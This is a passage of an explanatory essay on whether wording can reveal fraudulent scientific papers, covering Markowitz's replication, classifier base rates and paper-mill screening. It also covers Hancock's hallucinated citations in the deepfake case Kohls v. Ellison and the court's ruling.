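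Adjectives accounted for most of the difference in obfuscation between fraudulent papers and controls. Fraudulent papers had an adjective rate 0.53 standard deviations lower than the controls, and each standard deviation decrease in adjectives was associated with a 0.45 increase in obfuscation. Multiplying the two gives 0.24 of the total difference of 0.27, or 86% using the unrounded figures. The paths through distancing and references were each about 0.01 in size, and the references path ran in the opposite direction. Markowitz concluded that obfuscation may reflect details that fraudsters lack more than facts they intend to hide, which reverses the emphasis of the 2016 paper.

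But part of the result is built into the measurements. The jargon score is the share of words that aren't in LIWC's dictionary, and every adjective LIWC counts is in that dictionary, so each one also lowers the jargon score. Suppose an author replaces 40 of these adjectives in a 4,000-word paper with technical terms that aren't in the dictionary. The adjective rate falls by one percentage point and jargon rises by one point, or 0.28 standard deviations in Markowitz's sample, whatever the author's reasons for the change. Markowitz gives "more" as an example of both an adjective and a quantifier, so each use raises the adjective rate and lowers both jargon and abstraction.

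The published figures don't show how much of the 86% comes from this overlap. Recalculating the index without adjectives, or using a measure of detail that shares no words with the index, could show this. Even with either change, the analysis couldn't establish a motive, and neither could the 2016 word counts.

The shortage of adjectives is better evidence for reality monitoring than the mediation analysis. It doesn't depend on the index, it is about twice as large as the difference in obfuscation, and it matches the 2014 study's finding, which came from a different program. Adjective counts are still only a rough measure of remembered detail, since LIWC counts words like "more" and "new" as adjectives.

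Markowitz also found that the odds of a paper coming with open data were a little over a third as high for the fraudulent papers as for the controls. This fits either explanation, since authors may have little real data to share or good reason not to share data they have doctored.

### What the classifiers pick up

Markowitz trained several models to tell the 800 fraudulent papers from the controls. He kept each pair together so that no model was tested on the partner of a paper it had trained on. Sensitivity is the share of fraudulent papers that a model flags, and specificity is the share of genuine papers that it does not flag.

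| Model | Features | Accuracy | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five obfuscation features | 5 | 60.7% | 66.9% | 54.4% |
| All LIWC categories except word count and punctuation | 109 | 71.6% | 75.1% | 68.0% |
| Function words and phrases | 457 | 73.2% | 76.0% | 70.4% |
| Open vocabulary (common words and two-word phrases) | 9,087 | 75.6% | 77.4% | 73.9% |

The five-feature model's 60.7% accuracy supports the obfuscation hypothesis less than it appears to. The two groups differ by only 0.27 standard deviations on the index, so the best cut-off would classify about 55% of papers correctly. The model can do better because its weights are fitted to the data, which allows it to treat easy reading as a sign of fraud, the opposite of what the hypothesis predicts.

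The open-vocabulary result is close to the 76.0% that Braud and Søgaard reported for the older papers. Their worry about technical vocabulary looks less serious in the new sample, because function words such as "the", "of" and "but", which reveal little about a paper's topic, do nearly as well as the full vocabulary. In the LIWC model, one of the strongest predictors of fraud was less frequent use of words like "but" and "without". This resembles Braud and Søgaard's finding that fraudulent papers make fewer comparisons, and the obfuscation hypothesis does not predict it.

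However, function words vary with an author's first language. Markowitz matched the papers on journal, year and topic, but not on country, so the main weakness of the 2016 comparison remains. If authors from some countries are overrepresented among the retractions, a model can score well partly by picking up how they write English. Most of the papers it wrongly flagged would then be by honest authors from the same countries. The published results do not separate the effect of language background from that of fraud.

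Models that predict retraction for any reason have had similar difficulty. In *Predicting retracted research*, Fletcher and Stevenson (2025) gave their models titles, abstracts and details such as citation counts and the first author's country. The best model was right 68.2% of the time.

### When fraud is rare

There is now fairly good evidence that fraudulent and genuine papers differ in wording on average, at least among retracted biomedical papers. A classifier can also beat chance when half the papers it is tested on are fraudulent. Judging an individual paper is much harder, because far fewer than half the papers in a real journal are fraudulent.

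How often a flag is right depends on the base rate, the share of screened papers that are fraudulent. Nobody knows this figure. In surveys that Zubaly cites, about 1% of scientists admitted to fabricating or falsifying data at least once, but that is a share of scientists rather than papers, and some respondents may not have been honest. As an illustration, an editor might run the LIWC model on 10,000 papers, 1% of which are fraudulent.

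| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent | 75 | 25 | 100 |
| Genuine | 3,168 | 6,732 | 9,900 |
| Total | 3,243 | 6,757 | 10,000 |

Only 75 of the 3,243 flagged papers, or 2.3%, would be fraudulent. The model would classify 68% of all the papers correctly, while an editor who assumed that every paper was genuine would be right 99% of the time. If 5% of papers were fraudulent, 11% of the flags would be correct. At the 1% base rate, 2.9% of the open-vocabulary model's flags would be correct, only slightly more than the LIWC model's 2.3%. For half of the LIWC model's flags to be correct at that base rate, its false-positive rate would have to fall from 32% to below 0.8%, with no loss of sensitivity.

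These calculations also assume that undetected fraud reads like the fraud that journals have caught. That assumption may be wrong, particularly if careful fraudsters are harder to catch and better at imitating ordinary papers.

Khuder (2025), in *Opening Pandora's box*, describes such features of wording as warning signs that call for closer scrutiny, not proof of misconduct. That is sensible, but screening papers this way would still take a lot of work, since the LIWC model would flag about a third of them. Markowitz wrote that his models are "likely ineffective for prospective deception detection". He also called for studies that compare different forms of fraud, and for more studies that compare fraudulent and genuine papers by the same authors, as the Stapel study did.

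Screening for paper-mill articles works considerably better, probably because mills reuse templates. In *Machine learning based screening of potential paper mill publications in cancer research*, Scancar, Byrne and colleagues (2026) trained a model on titles and abstracts that was 91% accurate in testing. Many of the control papers came from elite journals or Nordic institutions, which may have made the test easier than real screening. The researchers estimated that if 10% of cancer papers came from mills, about 30% of the papers the model flagged would be false positives. By the same calculation, about 60% would be false positives if the true share were 3%, an earlier estimate for biology and medicine as a whole.

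Bless, Waldis and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing the Evolution of Scientific Misconduct*, tested models on both kinds of fraud. They used the F1 score, which combines the share of target papers a model catches with the share of its flags that are correct; a perfect score is 1. Their best models scored 0.93 on paper-mill articles but only 0.80 on papers with falsified or fabricated data, even though the comparison papers were highly cited and perhaps unusually easy to tell apart from the fraudulent ones. They suggested that someone who falsifies data may change only the results, leaving little trace in the text.

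## Hancock's false citations and the comparisons drawn with his research

In November 2024, opposing lawyers found that an article Hancock had cited in a declaration to a federal court did not exist. The citation was hallucinated, meaning that a language model had made it up. Anyone can check whether a cited work exists, whereas faked data may leave little trace in a paper's wording. The judge, journalists and bloggers all remarked on the irony, because Hancock is known for his research on deception.

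### The declaration

The case, *Kohls v. Ellison*, concerns a 2023 Minnesota law against spreading deepfakes to hurt a political candidate or influence an election. Deepfakes are realistic AI-generated imitations of a person's face or voice. Christopher Kohls, who posts political satire on YouTube as "Mr Reagan", and Mary Franson, a Republican state legislator, sued on free-speech grounds in September 2024. Kohls had made a parody campaign video with an AI imitation of Kamala Harris's voice, and the law has no exception for parody, according to *Kohls v. Ellison* (2024), a web page by the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute, one of the two legal groups representing the challengers. Kohls and Franson asked for a preliminary injunction, which would have stopped the state from enforcing the law during the case.

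Keith Ellison, the state's attorney general, responded on November 1 with declarations from two experts, Hancock and Jevin West, a misinformation researcher at the University of Washington. Ellison used them to argue that "counterspeech", or answering false speech with more speech, can't undo the harm deepfakes cause. Hancock's 12-page declaration had 15 citations, according to The Stanford Daily's *Stanford misinformation expert accused of using AI to fabricate court statement* (2024). He charged $600 an hour and signed the declaration under penalty of perjury.

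### How the false references came to light

On November 16 the challengers asked the court to exclude Hancock's declaration. One of their objections concerned an article cited as "Hwang et al., 2023", which supposedly showed that people struggle to spot deepfakes even when they know deepfakes exist. The journal was real, but the cited pages contained unrelated articles. The article's DOI, which should have been a permanent link to it, led to an error page. Searches for the title on Google, Bing and Google Scholar found nothing. Frank Bednarz, one of the challengers' lawyers, complained that Hancock or his assistants "didn't even bother to click" the link.

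The law professor Eugene Volokh then checked the rest of the references. In *Apparent AI Hallucinations in AI Misinformation Expert's Court Filing Supporting Anti-AI-Misinformation Law*, published on The Volokh Conspiracy, he reported that he couldn't find a second article, "Deepfakes and the Illusion of Authenticity". The challengers' motion had named only the first. Neither Volokh nor the challengers' lawyers had analyzed Hancock's writing style.

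### Hancock's explanation

On November 27, Hancock filed a second declaration acknowledging three citation errors, two of them hallucinations, according to the law firm Dechert (2024). The third citation listed the wrong authors for a real article.

Techdirt's *Professor Apologizes For Using Fake AI-Generated Citations* quotes Hancock's account of the two hallucinations at length. Hancock listed the declaration's main points as bullets in Microsoft Word, typing "[cite]" where he needed to add a source. He pasted some of the bullets into GPT-4o and asked it to draft a short paragraph from them. He had meant "[cite]" as a note to himself, but GPT-4o apparently treated it as an instruction and replaced it with an invented reference. Hancock pasted the paragraph back into Word and edited its substance. With the placeholder gone, nothing reminded him to add the real source, and he overlooked the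 false one.

Hancock apologized and wrote that he "did not intend to mislead the Court or counsel", as quoted in The Stanford Daily's *Stanford misinformation expert admits to ChatGPT 'hallucinations' in court statement* (2024). He also said he stood "firmly behind all of the substantive points".

Hancock's account is believable, and both the judge and Mike Masnick, who wrote the Techdirt article, accepted it. But Hancock could not remember his exact prompts, so he reconstructed them. His reconstructed prompt for the "Hwang" paragraph has the same points in the same order as the finished paragraph. This only weakly supports his account, because he could have worked backward from the text.

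Hancock's chat logs would have been better evidence. The challengers' lawyers said in *Plaintiffs' Response Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Keith Ellison's Motion* (Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute, 2024) that they had asked Ellison's office to have Hancock preserve the logs, and that the office had passed the request to his lawyer. They also asked how he could have edited the text "extensively" without noticing articles in his own field that he had never seen. The judge ruled without discussing the logs.

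The challengers also overstated their case when they described the declaration as "drafted by ChatGPT" in Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Plaintiffs' Reply Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion to Exclude* (2024). Hancock had said he wrote the outline himself and "sometimes" pasted points into GPT-4o for drafting. It is unknown how much of the final prose came from the model.

Hancock defended the substance of his declaration, but the source he later gave for one of its claims supports only a weaker version. He had cited a false reference for the statement, made under oath, that deepfake videos "are more likely to be believed than text-based misinformation". He said the correct source was a 2021 article he had written with Jeremy Bailenson, which the declaration already cited two paragraphs earlier. The challengers quoted that article as saying that people detect deception about equally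 well in text, audio and video. That passage doesn't directly contradict him, because it is about ordinary lies, such as those told in a videotaped interrogation, rather than fabricated videos. But the article says only that the impact of deepfakes "has the potential to be greater", and Hancock's own summary was that misleading audiovisual information "may be more likely to be trusted".

### The ruling

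Judge Laura Provinzino of the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota excluded Hancock's declaration on January 10, 2025, in her *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Plaintiffs' Motion to Exclude*. Courts apply looser rules of evidence to preliminary injunctions than to trials, so she considered the experts' competence, personal knowledge and credibility instead of putting their declarations through the full test for expert testimony.

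Provinzino did not believe Hancock had cited fake sources intentionally. She praised him and Ellison for admitting the errors promptly, did not dispute that he was qualified to testify about AI and deepfakes, and said she did not fault him for using AI in research. But she would not accept false statements in a sworn declaration, "innocent or not", and wrote that the fake citations shattered "his credibility with this Court". It particularly troubled her that Hancock normally checks the citations in his academic articles with reference software but had not done so here, when writing under penalty of perjury.

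The judge also refused Ellison's request to file a corrected version. She suggested that lawyers may now have to ask their witnesses whether they used AI and how they checked the results. Almost a year later, Greenberg Traurig's *Expert Testimony in the Age of Generative AI* (2025) used the case to give lawyers similar advice.

Losing Hancock's declaration seems to have done the state little harm. The judge admitted West's declaration, which covered much of the same ground, and denied the injunction the same day. She found that the law did not cover Kohls's videos, which he had labeled as parody, and that Franson had waited too long to ask for an injunction. Neither finding depended on how persuasive deepfakes are. A federal appeals court upheld the decision in February 2026, citing Franson's 16-month delay, according to Bloomberg Law's *Minnesota Political Deepfake Ban to Stay in Place During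 Lawsuit* (2026).

### Who drew the comparison

Provinzino wrote of "the irony" that Hancock, "a credentialed expert on the dangers of AI and misinformation", had relied too heavily on AI in a case about those dangers. Masnick, who said he knows and likes Hancock, had already noted "some amount of irony". He thought the real mistake was letting a language model draft any part of a sworn declaration. Volokh, borrowing the title of the nonexistent article, called the episode "a cautionary tale for researchers about the illusion of authenticity", though he was sure it was an innocent mistake.

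Other commentators brought up Hancock's work on deception. The *Minnesota Reformer*'s first report, reposted by the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute, quoted his Stanford biography, which calls him "well-known for his research on how people use deception with technology". *A Show Of Hands, Now* (2024), a much more hostile post on the blog Ethics Alarms, quoted the same line and joked that he apparently knew the subject very well. Ethan Baron, in *Stanford AI expert's credibility shattered by fake, AI-created sources*, added that Hancock "has studied irony extensively". Baron's article quotes the judge's qualifier "with this Court", but its headline omits it.

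Hancock's introductory communication course at Stanford had just reached the topic of citations, and one student told The Stanford Daily that it was "ironic" to hear him lecture on them. Chance Layton of the National Association of Scholars said in The College Fix's *Experts weigh in on 'misinformation' scholar who used fake AI citations* that Hancock's use of AI contributed to a "lack of confidence in expertise".

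These commentators compared the errors with Hancock's reputation as an expert on deception and misinformation, most of them in a sentence or two. None mentioned the Stapel study or the obfuscation index.

The challengers' lawyers made a more specific comparison with Hancock's own earlier statements. They cited *AI-Mediated Communication*, a 2020 article by Hancock, Mor Naaman and Karen Levy, as suggesting that people should disclose when AI has helped write their messages. Hancock's first declaration had not disclosed any AI help. They also quoted a February 2023 interview in which he warned that language models can "make stuff up" and can take a lot of work to get good results from. This criticism is harder to answer than the jokes, because he knew about the risk almost two years before he filed the declaration.

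### What the errors mean for the fraud studies

Failing to check despite knowing the risk is careless, but the fraud studies assume a writer who knows that the claims are false. Hancock said he didn't know the citations were false, and the judge believed him. GPT-4o also drafted at least part of the two paragraphs, so their wording would be weak evidence of his state of mind.

The errors in Hancock's declaration are not evidence against the studies' findings. Both studies came out years before ChatGPT, so their reference lists can't contain citations it invented. More importantly, Braud and Søgaard's reanalysis and Markowitz's replication tested the 2016 results without Hancock's involvement. The studies do have weaknesses, but these are unrelated to the declaration's false citations.

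The episode bears on an idea in Markowitz and Hancock's 2016 paper, which treated long reference lists as a possible obfuscation tactic because references can make a paper look credible and take effort to check. No commentator connected this idea with the declaration, though the challengers came close to doing so when they accused Hancock of treating citations like "ornaments on a Christmas tree".

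The two invented references lent the declaration some unearned credibility. Neither Hancock nor the attorney general's office caught them, and the challengers' motion mentioned only one. But they were easy to expose by trying the links. It takes more work to show that a real source doesn't support the claim attached to it, as the argument over Hancock's 2021 article illustrates. An author who wanted to burden skeptical readers would do better to cite real but barely relevant sources than invented ones. Counting references wouldn't reveal either tactic, and in Markowitz's 2026 sample the fraudulent papers had slightly fewer references than the genuine ones.

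Scientific journals also publish invented references. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, estimated that four large collections of papers gained 146,932 hallucinated citations in 2025. They measured how far untraceable references had risen above their level before language models came into wide use, and assumed that the trend up to August continued through December. They also followed 2,241 biology preprints with untraceable references through to journal publication, and about 85% of those references remained. The false references were mostly spread across many papers, with few in each, much like the two among Hancock's 15. Hancock is atypical, though, because researchers who cited nonexistent works had generally published much less than their peers.

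The lawyer Nathan Schachtman has joked about using the obfuscation index against expert witnesses. On his website, Schachtman Law, he summarized the 2016 study and said he couldn't wait to show that an opponent's expert had "crossed the obfuscation line". The post is undated, cites nothing later than 2016 and doesn't mention *Kohls v. Ellison*, so there is no reason to read it as a comment on Hancock's declaration. The idea wouldn't work in practice because the index is too inaccurate even for scientific papers, let alone for reports written for a court.
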